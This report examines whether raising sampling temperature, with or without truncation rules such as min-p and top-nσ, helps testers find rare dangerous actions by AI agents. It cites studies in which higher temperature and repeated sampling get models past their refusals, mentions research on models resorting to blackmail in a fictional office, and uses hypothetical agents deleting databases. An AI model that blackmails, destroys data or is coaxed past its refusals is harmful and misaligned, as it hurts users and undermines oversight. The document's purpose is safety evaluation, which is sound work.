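For min-p, the odds rule gives the exact cutoff. Let $r$ be a token's probability divided by the top token's, both at a temperature of 1. Tempering changes this ratio to $r^{1/T}$. As Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, describe the method, the software applies the temperature first and the cutoff second. With min-p at 0.1, a token therefore survives only if

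$$r^{1/T} \ge 0.1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r \ge 0.1^{T}$$

The next table sets this cutoff beside the results for the 9B agent.

| Temperature | Least likely token kept, relative to the top token | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | not tested |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | not tested |

With this setting, a dangerous token 10,000 times less likely than the top token can't appear until the temperature reaches 4. The agent would almost certainly be useless at that temperature, since the text Roush and colleagues sampled with the same setting was already incoherent at 3.

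In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model predicts the next word in a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, "sunlight" 1.3% and "water" 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, min-p keeps "sunlight" and drops "water", which is almost exactly at the 1-in-1,000 cutoff.

Lowering min-p admits rarer tokens but makes the text collapse at a lower temperature. In the story tests, text stayed coherent up to a temperature of about 1.3 with min-p at 0.02, about 1.6 at 0.1, and beyond 2.5 at 0.3. By the same formula, the rarest tokens these settings can reach while the text is still coherent are about 1 in 160, 1 in 40 and 1 in 20, respectively. A low min-p with a small increase in temperature therefore reaches rarer tokens than a high min-p with a large increase, although none of the three settings comes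 close to 1 in 10,000.

### Why top-nσ finds even less

Text sampled with top-nσ stays coherent at high temperatures because temperature doesn't change which tokens the method keeps. Dividing every logit by $T$ shrinks the standard deviation and each token's gap to the top logit by the same factor, so a token that makes the cutoff at temperature 1 makes it at any temperature. Tang and colleagues prove this, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proves the same property for another sampling rule.

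With $n$ at 1 and a typical standard deviation of 1.9, the cutoff is $e^{-1.9}$, or about 15% of the top token's probability. A token at 1 in 10,000 is excluded at every temperature. Including it would require an $n$ of about 4.8, above the limit of 3.46 that Tang and colleagues derive to keep noise out. Roush and colleagues found that the collapse returned as $n$ increased.

A top-nσ agent at a temperature of 2 is also less random than its temperature suggests. In the story tests, top-nσ left only one token at about half of all steps, where temperature has no effect. For a danger that depends on one very unlikely token, plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is better because it will eventually produce that token, whereas top-nσ never will.

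Roush and colleagues also forced top-nσ to keep at least two tokens at every step. At a temperature of 1 this changed almost nothing, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled. At 2, that token's odds rise to one in a thousand, and allowing one extra token per step was enough to cause most of the damage. Format errors in the coding agents went from 0.06 per run to 9.6, and in one test the share of issues resolved fell to 22%.

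### Truncating before tempering

Text stays coherent if min-p selects the permitted tokens at a temperature of 1, before the temperature is raised. But with min-p at 0.1, this permits only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token at temperature 1, and raising the temperature afterwards can't add any others.

The order also limits how much a permitted token can gain. As the temperature approaches infinity, the kept tokens become equally likely, so a token that started at a tenth of the top token's probability can gain at most a factor of 10 relative to it. Once the kept tokens are almost equally likely, raising the temperature further has very little effect.

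Top-p benefits less from the change. At a temperature of 1 it keeps a median of two tokens but an average of 73, because it keeps many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps. When Roush and colleagues selected its permitted tokens at a temperature of 1 and then sampled from them at 2, text quality was 2.7 out of 10, compared with 1.0 in the usual order and 4.7 at a temperature of 1. They tested the two orders on writing and on structured output such as tables, but not on agents.

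Testers may unintentionally truncate before applying temperature, because llama.cpp does so by default. The Debian manual page for *llama-server*, its server program, lists defaults of 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p. Someone who changes only the temperature, to 2 for example, will get fluent rollouts, but every sampled token will have been at least a twentieth as likely as the top one before the temperature was applied. A clean result from that test would provide no evidence about rarer tokens.

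Truncating first suits an agent that already runs with truncation. If the deployed agent uses top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, then high-temperature rollouts restricted to the tokens those settings permit contain only tokens the deployed agent could have chosen.

### Dangerous actions made of likely tokens

Truncation removes unlikely tokens, but an action can be unlikely without containing any. Suppose an agent deletes a database only after six unusual choices, such as skipping a check or assuming that a folder is a copy. Each choice has a probability of 20%, against 80% for the usual one. All six together have a probability of about 1 in 15,600. But each is still a quarter as likely as the usual choice, so min-p at 0.1 and top-nσ at its typical cutoff both allow all six.

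At a temperature of 2, the probability of each unusual choice rises from 20% to a third. The sequence then has a probability of 1 in 729, about 21 times as high as before, with no nonsense tokens added. If the agent must also take the 80% option at ten further steps, the sequence becomes only about 3.5 times as likely.

A strict truncation rule at a high temperature can find failures that build up through several plausible decisions, but it will miss any that depend on a single very unlikely token. Neither Roush and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues measured which kind is more common among dangerous actions. If a model's weights are downloadable, a tester can check each known failure by dividing each token's probability by that of the top token at the same step. If the lowest ratio is below the cutoff, the truncated search could never have found that rollout.

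## Do harmful outputs become more frequent at higher temperature?

Models are less reliable at refusing requests they normally refuse when the temperature is higher. In the broadest set of measurements, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly doubled the share of refused requests that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. Other studies found almost no change, or even a decrease, partly because they used lower temperatures, tested different requests and scored garbled text differently. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single replies to harmful requests, which are poor predictors of what an agent does with its tools.

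### Refusals at temperatures of 1 to 2

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, an early study by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), found that changing sampling settings such as temperature was enough to make models produce many more harmful replies, even after safety training. This raised the question of how much of the increase comes from temperature and how much from trying many times.

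Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest data on this in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They recorded each model's greedy reply, then sampled ten replies of up to 128 tokens to every prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and a separate filter identified garbled text.

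For prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, 84% to 98% of its replies at a temperature of 2 were still coherent refusals, depending on the model and prompt set, with an average of 91.9%. A tester who draws many samples cares more about whether any of them fails, so the next table shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal.

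| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The average rate across models rises from 11% at a temperature of 1 to 16% and then to 23% at 2, so the rate at 1 is already about half the rate at 2. Llama-3.1-8B refused most consistently at a temperature of 1 and had the largest proportional increase, about fivefold. Qwen2.5-7B refused least consistently and had the smallest, about 1.5-fold. The odds rule predicts this pattern, since flattening the distribution raises the probability of the rarest outcomes by the largest proportion. However, the other five models show no clear order, and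 Llama ran with a different truncation rule.

A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. The model had mistakenly refused some harmless prompts, and a reply can also engage with a harmful request without giving dangerous help. In one group of 31 prompts, the judges labeled 104 of 310 replies at temperature 2 as coherent non-refusals, but only 31 replies as harmful.

Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the replies to these prompts were harmful. They give no matching figure for a temperature of 1, so it isn't clear whether temperature affected this rate.

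All seven models ran with truncation. Six used their developers' default settings, which kept at most 20 or 64 tokens at each step, and Llama used p-less truncation. The increases in the table therefore come from replies made of fairly likely tokens. They don't measure how often a model would produce a harmful reply that depends on a much rarer token.

### What changes inside the model

Howard and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They selected features that tended to be active when the model refused, then measured how often these were active during the first four tokens of replies to harmful prompts. One feature was active on 48.7% of these tokens at temperature 1 and 41.4% at temperature 2. Another fell from 32.7% to 28.9%. Control features that were active about as often as the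 refusal features barely changed.

The drop must come from the words the model has already sampled. Temperature acts only after the model has computed its logits, so the model's internal state at the end of the prompt is the same at every temperature. That state contains most of the information about whether the model will refuse. More than 99% of the time, a simple classifier given this state could rank a prompt the model would refuse above one it would answer.

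Sampling then determines how the reply begins. For harmful prompts that received a standard refusal under greedy decoding, 57% of replies at a temperature of 2 began with the same four tokens as that refusal, and their features were just as active. Another 19% began with a recognizable refusal in different words. In those replies, the first feature was active at only 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% in replies that began with the same four tokens.

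This is evidence that unusual openings reduce activity in the internal features that accompany a refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model was about to comply, because these features partly track the wording of refusals. A model that refuses in unfamiliar words would also show less activity.

### More samples and flatter distributions

Drawing more replies makes a failure more likely to appear, even at the same temperature. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 4.3% of individual replies were coherent non-refusals at a temperature of 1 and 6.2% were at a temperature of 2, so doubling the temperature made a failure about 1.4 times as likely in each reply. Drawing ten replies at a temperature of 1 exposed a failure on 17.2% of prompts, four times the rate for a single reply. The comparison is approximate because the 17.2% also covers some harmless prompts, but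 for this model the extra samples clearly mattered more than the extra temperature.

In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) drew far more samples. They tested four open models on 100 prompts from each of four sets of harmful requests, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. On average, a classifier judged at least one reply harmful for 45% of prompts with 16 replies per prompt, 70% with 64 and 96.5% with 1,024. The researchers slightly altered every prompt to make the replies more varied, so these aren't rates for plain requests.

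Beyer, Scholten and colleagues likewise raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points by sampling repeatedly at a temperature of only 0.7 (*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, 2025).

Drawing more samples helps more on some prompts than on others. If every prompt in Hajra and colleagues' tests had the same failure rate, going from 16 replies to 64 would have raised the success rate from 45% to 91%. It rose only to 70%, which suggests that some prompts fail often and others very rarely. Results also differ between models. On one set of prompts, the larger Qwen3-32B produced a harmful reply for only 15% of prompts with 64 replies and 56% with 1,024.

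Hajra and colleagues also varied the temperature for Qwen2.5-7B with the number of replies fixed at 64. The success rate rose with temperature on all four sets of prompts. But measuring whether any of 64 replies fails can magnify a small effect. If the failure rate per reply rises from 1% to 1.4%, the chance of at least one failure in 64 rises from 47% to 59%. With a single reply, the same change would be only 0.4 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect.

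The increase didn't hold for every way of sampling. The same researchers built a search method that starts many short replies and extends only those that differ most from one another. With this method, success on one set of prompts peaked at a temperature of 1 and fell at higher temperatures, which they attribute to replies becoming too random. Garbled text differs from everything else, so a method that selects for variety may be especially likely to keep it.

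### Why some studies find no increase

Two other sets of experiments used temperatures no higher than 1. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with no truncation, and a judge labeled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. But full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%.

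*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found a small increase in failures at higher temperatures for one model. Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google, failed on 5.5% of replies at a temperature of 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The experiment used 100 replies per prompt at each temperature, according to a shorter paper about it, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026).

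Broadwater then ran four models, including the same Gemma model, on 90 new prompts at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The failure rate stayed roughly level for three of them and fell from about 8% to about 3% for the fourth, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

| Study | Models | Temperatures | Replies per prompt | How the judge treats garbled text | Result as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
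| Howard and colleagues | 7 open models | 1 to 2 | 10 | Labels it separately | Refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal roughly double |
| Hajra and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Varied | 64 | Probably as safe | More prompts get a harmful reply |
| Broadwater, first test | Gemma 3N E4B | 0 to 1 | 100 | As a failure | Failures rise from 5.5% to 7.6% |
| Broadwater, second test | 4 models | 0 to 0.8 | Up to 100 | As a failure | Level for three models, lower for one |
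| Larsen | 4 open models | 0 to 1 | 5 | Has no label for it | Labels vary more, but compliance is lowest at 1 |

Larsen suggests that compliance may have fallen because high-temperature replies were less coherent and so failed to engage with the request. That may be part of the reason, but most models still write coherently at a temperature of 1. Another likely reason is that a higher temperature flattens the output distribution, which makes a model's usual response less likely, whether that is to refuse or to comply.

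For example, suppose that a model complies 1 time in 10,000 on 90 prompts and 90% of the time on ten others. If each reply is a single choice between refusing and complying, the odds rule gives these results:

| Prompts | Compliance at temperature 1 | Compliance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the model almost always refuses | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 10 that the model usually answers | 90% | 75% |
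| All 100 | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Compliance becomes 99 times as common on the first group but still falls overall. Howard and colleagues measured refusals on prompts that the model had already refused under greedy decoding, so the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. Larsen averaged over all harmful prompts, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

The same thing happened with a real model in the data from Howard and colleagues. On one set of prompts, Gemma-4-E2B at a temperature of 2 stopped refusing about 5.5% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Its refusal rate over all the prompts in that set that it should have refused still rose slightly, from 83.5% to 85.1%, because it began refusing some that it had answered before. This was an exception, since the overall refusal rate was lower at a temperature of 2 than under greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 combinations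 of seven models and three sets of prompts.

A tester looking for rare actions should focus on tasks where the agent normally behaves safely, because new failures can appear there even when the average failure rate across all tasks stays the same.

Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with a compliance rate of 45.9%, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Much of the variation in a set of "harmful" prompts may come from requests where the model has no firm tendency either way, and these reveal little about rare failures.

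### How judges score garbled text

The way a judge scores garbled text can reverse the measured trend in harmful outputs as temperature rises. In a trial run, Howard and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B at its default top-p of 0.9. Their filter flagged 70.5% of replies as garbled at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2. Counting garbled text as a failure would have produced a failure rate of almost 100% at a temperature of 2, while counting it as safe would have produced a rate of almost zero. Neither rate would have measured how readily the model complies with harmful requests.

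The distortion is smaller with stricter truncation, but the scoring rule still matters. The next table shows three ways of scoring the same Qwen2.5-7B replies to harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. The last row shows the results a simple judge would give if it looked only for standard refusal openings such as "I'm sorry".

| What counts as a failure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
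|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent non-refusals | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Coherent non-refusals and garbled text | 4.4% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Anything without a standard refusal opening | 27.5% | 38.3% | 52.7% |

Counting garbled text as a failure makes the increase look about 60% larger, at 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.9. Checking whether a response opens with a familiar refusal phrase is far worse. At higher temperatures the model kept refusing but in less familiar words, and this method would wrongly count most of that change as compliance.

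The same problem affects the lowest survival rate that Howard and colleagues report, 84%, because they count garbled replies as lost refusals. That figure comes from Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts, where up to 7.2% of its replies were garbled, so garbled text could account for a large part of the 16% of refusals that disappeared. The results for ten replies don't have this problem, because they include only coherent non-refusals.

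Broadwater counted garbled text as a failure, which probably explains the surprising fall in GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate. At a temperature of 0, 6.1% of its replies were garbled, 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% failed to refuse clearly. Eliminating the last two would have lowered the failure rate by only 1.8 percentage points, so most of the five-point drop must have come from fewer garbled replies. Greedy decoding can cause repetitive loops, and a little randomness may have reduced them.

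The definition of failure can matter more than temperature even when no text is garbled. In the second test, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time at a temperature of 0, but only 5.4% of its replies were harmful. The other failures were replies that didn't explicitly refuse, which the judge counted as failures even if they contained no direct harmful instructions. Counting them added 14 percentage points to the failure rate, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 added about two in the first test.

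Judges also make mistakes on readable text, and the chance of at least one mistake per prompt grows with the number of replies. If a judge wrongly labels 1 safe reply in 1,000 as harmful, it will report a false success on 1.6% of prompts with 16 replies each and 64% with 1,024. Some of the near-total success that Hajra and colleagues found with 1,024 replies could therefore be judging error. An error rate of this size is realistic, since Larsen's judge gave conflicting labels to identical replies in 0.44% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5.

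The judges can also miss failures by labeling them as refusals. Howard and colleagues had three people check 50 replies, half of which the judges had called refusals. The people agreed with the judges on all 25 non-refusals but thought that five of the 25 replies labeled as refusals weren't refusals. The true non-refusal rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the reported ones. Measuring how temperature affects this error would require repeating the check at each temperature.

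### From single replies to an agent's actions

These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusals usually come in the first few words of a reply, which makes them unusually easy to prevent by raising the temperature, because one unexpected opening can change the whole reply and little can go wrong before it. An agent's dangerous action, however, often comes after many steps of coherent work, which a higher temperature can disrupt.

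These chat tests also differ from agent tasks in that the user asks for something harmful, and safety training has taught the model to recognize such requests. An agent that deletes a database while freeing disk space was given an ordinary request, so there may be no refusal for a higher temperature to weaken. A doubling of non-refusals in chat therefore doesn't imply that destructive commands would double.

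None of the experiments described here counted an agent's unsafe tool actions at temperatures above 1. South Korea's safety institute came closest in the agent tests mentioned earlier, but it tested temperatures only up to 1. Broadwater leaves multi-step tool-using agents to future work.

Filling this gap would take many rollouts. Suppose an agent's rate of dangerous actions rose from 4.3% to 6.2%, as the rate of non-refusals did for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester would need about 2,200 rollouts at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.10% and 0.14%, the tester would need about 117,000 rollouts at each temperature, which would cost about $470,000 per temperature at the earlier price of $4 per rollout.

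A useful test would also need to record dangerous actions, malformed tool calls and unfinished tasks separately. If an agent breaks down after five steps, before it can delete a database, a judge that records only whether harm occurred would count that rollout as safe.

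## Are the failures found at high temperature the ones the agent would commit in deployment?

The deployed agent would commit some of the failures found at high temperature, but raising the temperature also causes failures that it would practically never commit, and their share grows with the temperature. None of the studies described here measured that share for agents. The nearest evidence comes from a small chat model. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of producing rare outputs from that model and found none that both took little compute and matched the rare outputs the model really produces. Testers therefore have to check the failures they find, and with access to the model's weights they can often tell which ones the added randomness caused.

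### Three ways to delete a database

Suppose the agent that frees up space on a server deletes the main database during a run at a temperature of 1.5.

The deletion may be a rare mistake that the agent would also make in deployment. In that case, the agent comes across the database folder, assumes without checking that it is an unused copy, and deletes it. The deployed agent does this about once in 10,000 runs, and the higher temperature only made it more frequent.

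A dangerous action found at high temperature may instead be a slip. For example, the agent might be writing a command to delete the folder /srv/db/cache when the software samples a stray space after "db". The command would then target two folders, /srv/db and /cache, and the first one holds the database.

Alternatively, the agent may have responded sensibly to an earlier error in its context. Suppose that forty steps earlier, while making notes on the server's folders, it sampled a very unlikely token and wrote "unused" instead of "in use" beside the database. The deployed agent would probably also delete the folder if it read that note, but it would almost never write the note itself.

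Most slips in shell commands are harmless because the command fails. The dangerous ones leave a command that still runs and can look normal. Roush and colleagues hid 16 pairs of keys and values in novels up to a million tokens long and asked models for the values. At a temperature of 1.5 and the full million tokens, models answered 75% correctly with top-nσ truncation and 48% with no truncation. The researchers attribute the errors to models being less certain of an answer in a longer text, so that sampling from the tail produces wrong digits. An agent copying a process number or a folder name out of a long log could make the same kind of error without visibly garbling the command.

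The best evidence on corrupted contexts comes from an arithmetic experiment. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total over many turns. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, which is encouraging because most current agents reason. But this resistance may not carry over to agents' other mistakes, because a model can recompute a wrong total from the numbers in front of it, while a false note about a folder may be the only information the agent has.

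Counting failures can't separate these cases. In his question-answering tests, La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 outputs without telling it which model or temperature produced them. Among the Llama-3.1 outputs that hit the length limit, all those sampled at a temperature of 1.3 were degenerate text, while all those sampled at 0.7 were coherent answers cut off by the limit. Counting only the outputs that hit the limit would have suggested that a higher temperature made the same failure more common.

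### The behavior posterior

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of rollout $y$ under the deployed policy, $S$ the set of rollouts that show the dangerous behavior, and $p(S)$ their total probability. The behavior posterior is the distribution of the deployed policy's own rollouts, restricted to those in $S$:

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } S$$

An easy but slow way to sample exactly from $p_S$, the deployed agent's distribution of failures, is to run the agent repeatedly and keep only the failures, which takes $1/p(S)$ rollouts per failure on average. A high-temperature policy $q$ has its own distribution of failures, $q_S$, defined in the same way. The failures found at high temperature are the ones the agent would commit in deployment to the extent that $q_S$ matches $p_S$. Both distributions describe only the runs that failed, so they don't show how often either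 policy fails.

When the failure is a single token, the odds rule gives $q_S$ exactly:

$$q_S(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j^{1/T}}$$

Raising the temperature therefore also flattens the distribution of failures. For example, an agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the database through a coherent decision, and a 1 in a billion chance of deleting it through each of 1,000 possible slips. At a temperature of 1, slips would cause about 1% of the deletions. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

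| Temperature | Deletions caused by slips | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 6% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.36 | 2.96 |

The last two columns measure the mismatch between $p_S$ and $q_S$ with KL divergence, taken in each direction:

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\ln \frac{p_S(y)}{q_S(y)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_S}\left[\ln \frac{q_S(y)}{p_S(y)}\right]$$

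Forward KL averages over the real failures and is large when the sampler rarely produces them, so it measures coverage. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's failures and is large when they would be rare among the real ones, so it measures realism. Both are zero only if the two distributions are identical. Raising $e$ to the KL gives a typical ratio between a failure's probabilities under the two distributions. At a temperature of 2, the reverse KL is 2.96, so the sampler's failures are typically about 19 times as common among its own failures as among the real ones.

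In this example, raising the temperature reduces realism more than coverage. At a temperature of 2, coherent decisions still cause a quarter of the deletions, so a tester would find them, but most of the deletions found would be slips.

Strict truncation removes the slips, which makes the remaining failures more realistic. But if it also removes a token required for a real failure, the sampler can never produce that failure, and the forward KL is infinite.

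### Numbskulls and buffoons

A toy example from an online discussion of rare failures shows how a search can find many failures and still miss the most common one. A model calls its user a buffoon once in 100,000 replies and a numbskull once in a million. A less safe version says "numbskull" all the time but almost never "buffoon". As a tester mixes more of the less safe version into the original, insults become more frequent, but nearly all of them are "numbskull". Extrapolating from these back to the original model would put its rate of insults at about 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

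Temperature does better here because it uses only the model's own probabilities and never changes which of two tokens at the same step is more likely. At a temperature of 2, "buffoon" is still 3.2 times as likely as "numbskull", and the forward KL is only 0.07, compared with about 6 for a sampler whose insults were 99.9% "numbskull".

This advantage holds for a single step but can disappear over several. With the thick nonsense tail from the earlier example, about 9% of the remaining rollouts turn to nonsense at each token at a temperature of 1.5. If "buffoon" came after 20 more coherent tokens than "numbskull", "numbskull" would become the more common insult. A high temperature therefore favors failures that need few coherent tokens beforehand, even if the deployed agent's usual failures need more.

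### A billion labeled responses

Measuring coverage requires a supply of real failures, which testers of rare behavior lack. Xun and colleagues got around this by using a model small enough to sample on a huge scale. They drew 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens each from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 ordinary user prompts, a billion in all, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. They then labeled every reply by text search for seven behaviors, including profanity, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. They built 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behavior whose probability on that prompt was between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

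Each method had to build a sampler that showed the behavior in at least 10% of its replies. The researchers compared the replies that showed it with real examples they had held back. In one task, the behavior was swearing when asked what "get sandbagged" means, which the model does about once in 18,000 replies. The table shows some of the results for this task.

| Method | Forward KL, capped at 50 | Reverse KL | Replies with profanity |
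|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real failures | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18% |
| GFlowNet, a method that trains the model on its own samples | 9.1 | 2.8 | 88% |
| System prompt chosen for realism | 25.1 | 25.2 | 28% |
| System prompt chosen for its hit rate | 29.3 | 28.9 | 92% |
| Steering | 50.0 | 47.3 | 20% |

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, did worst. Its forward KL equals the cap, so nearly every real example was about as improbable under steering as the scale could record. The steered example that Xun and colleagues print is a string of invented words that includes a profanity, whereas the real failure is a fluent but wrong explanation of the phrase. A text search counts both as hits because the explanation also contains a profanity.

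Fine-tuning on real failures came close to the posterior, but only after 3.7 million runs of the model, most of them used to find the failures to train on. Steering needed about 33,000. Across the benchmark, methods that wrote prompts or steered the model stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, and fine-tuning needed about a million to match them. The other training methods almost never beat fine-tuning with the same number of runs.

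The comparison doesn't test high-temperature sampling as a method. Only GFlowNet varies the temperature, and only for some of its training replies. High-temperature sampling would probably have failed most of the 21 tasks because it couldn't reach the 10% hit rate. The gain in the earlier single-token example was at most about 30-fold, which would be enough on only eight tasks. It might pass the Chinese-character tasks easily, since Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens and a nonsense reply would often include one, but almost all of those hits would be nonsense.

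The benchmark still has two practical lessons for anyone raising the temperature. The first comes from the two system prompts in the table. Across 108 pairs of prompts and behaviors, choosing the prompt that produced the behavior most often gave the least faithful samples of all the selection rules tested. By the same logic, a tester who picks the temperature that yields the most failures is likely to pick one that is too high. The rule that worked best estimates realism as well:

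$$\ln(\text{hit rate of } q) + \text{average over hits of } \ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\approx\; \ln p(S) - \text{reverse KL}$$

Since $p(S)$ is the same for every candidate, the most realistic one has the highest score. (The benchmark's version also adjusts for candidates with few hits.) With open weights, a tester can compute this score for each temperature.

Mixing a sampler with the original model for the first few tokens, then letting the original finish the reply, usually made the samples more faithful in both directions. The equivalent for temperature would be to raise it for a few steps and then return to the deployment setting. From then on, the agent would act as the deployed agent would in the same situation, although that situation might still be unrealistic.

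How far these results carry over to agents is uncertain. The methods that need no training also had high KLs on two models of about 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviors, for which replies could run to 2,048 tokens. Part of the reason is that KL adds up over tokens, and this makes it a harsh measure for an agent. If each of 100,000 tokens contributed only 0.001, the total would be 100, even if the agent deleted the same database for the same reason and merely phrased its notes differently. If a tester sorts failures into kinds, the total splits exactly into two parts:

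$$\text{KL of full rollouts} = \text{KL of kinds} + \text{average KL within each kind}$$

A low total therefore guarantees that the kinds match, but they can also match when the total is high. The first part matters most to someone building a monitor or changing permissions.

### Scoring a failure at the deployment temperature

The easiest way to check an individual failure is to feed its rollout back through the model and compute each token's probability at the deployment temperature. The table shows the expected results of this test and two others.

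| Test | Real tail action | Slip | Corrupted context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the tokens | Unlikely tokens, but plausible ones | An extremely unlikely token in the command | An extremely unlikely token earlier on |
| Resume just before the act | Anything from very rare to frequent | Almost never repeats | Often repeats |
| Replay from a clean context | Occasionally repeats | Almost never repeats | Almost never repeats |

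Call a token extremely unlikely if its probability at the deployment temperature is below 1 in a trillion. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, all such tokens have a combined probability of at most 1.6 in 10 million at any step, so a rollout of 100,000 tokens at that temperature has at most a 1.6% chance of containing one. If an agent deletes a database in a high-temperature rollout because it sampled such a token, the raised temperature almost certainly caused the failure.

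Many small oddities can corrupt a context without any single token standing out. A second measure, surprise minus entropy, can detect them. A token's surprise is $-\ln p$, and Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the expected surprise of a token the model samples normally equals the entropy at that step. Over a long rollout at a temperature of 1, the difference should therefore average close to zero. At higher temperatures the average is positive. In the three-token server example, tokens sampled at a temperature of 2 have an average surprise of 0.99, against an entropy of 0.44. A tester can apply this measure to the text before the deletion to see whether the agent was already in an unfamiliar context.

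Scoring can't settle every case. A real tail action also contains unlikely tokens, so someone has to judge whether a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is a strange decision or a typing error. The probability of one exact rollout is also a poor estimate of the probability of the behavior, because the agent could delete the database in many other wordings. Scoring also requires the token probabilities, which outsiders can't get for the newest closed models.

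### Resuming just before the act

For the next test, the tester has to restore the rollout's text, the files and the state of every tool to what they were before the deletion. The tester then sets the temperature back to 1 and lets the agent continue from that point many times.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this technique in *Thought Branches* to study why models resort to blackmail in a fictional office scenario. They took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and, from every sentence, regenerated the rest of the trace 100 times. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a relatively large effect on the outcome, while sentences about its own survival had almost none, even though they look like the motive. A tester can work backward through a rollout in the same way to find the step where deletion became likely, then check whether that step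 was plausible.

If 60 of 100 continuations delete the database, the deletion wasn't a slip, but the test hasn't shown that the deployed agent would ever reach the point where the continuations start. If none delete it, the rule of three only puts the deletion rate from that point below about 3%. A real but rare failure in which the deletion itself is the unlikely step would also produce zero out of 100.

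The two tests are more informative together than alone, because multiplying the probability of an unlikely token by the failure rate after it gives the chance that the deployed agent, once it reaches that point, fails by way of that token.

| Unlikely step | Its probability at temperature 1 | Deletions in 100 continuations | Chance of failing this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides not to check the folder | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
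| Agent writes "unused" by mistake | 1 in a billion | 50 | 1 in 2 billion |

The false note leads to a deletion ten times as often, yet it matters 100,000 times less to the deployed agent.

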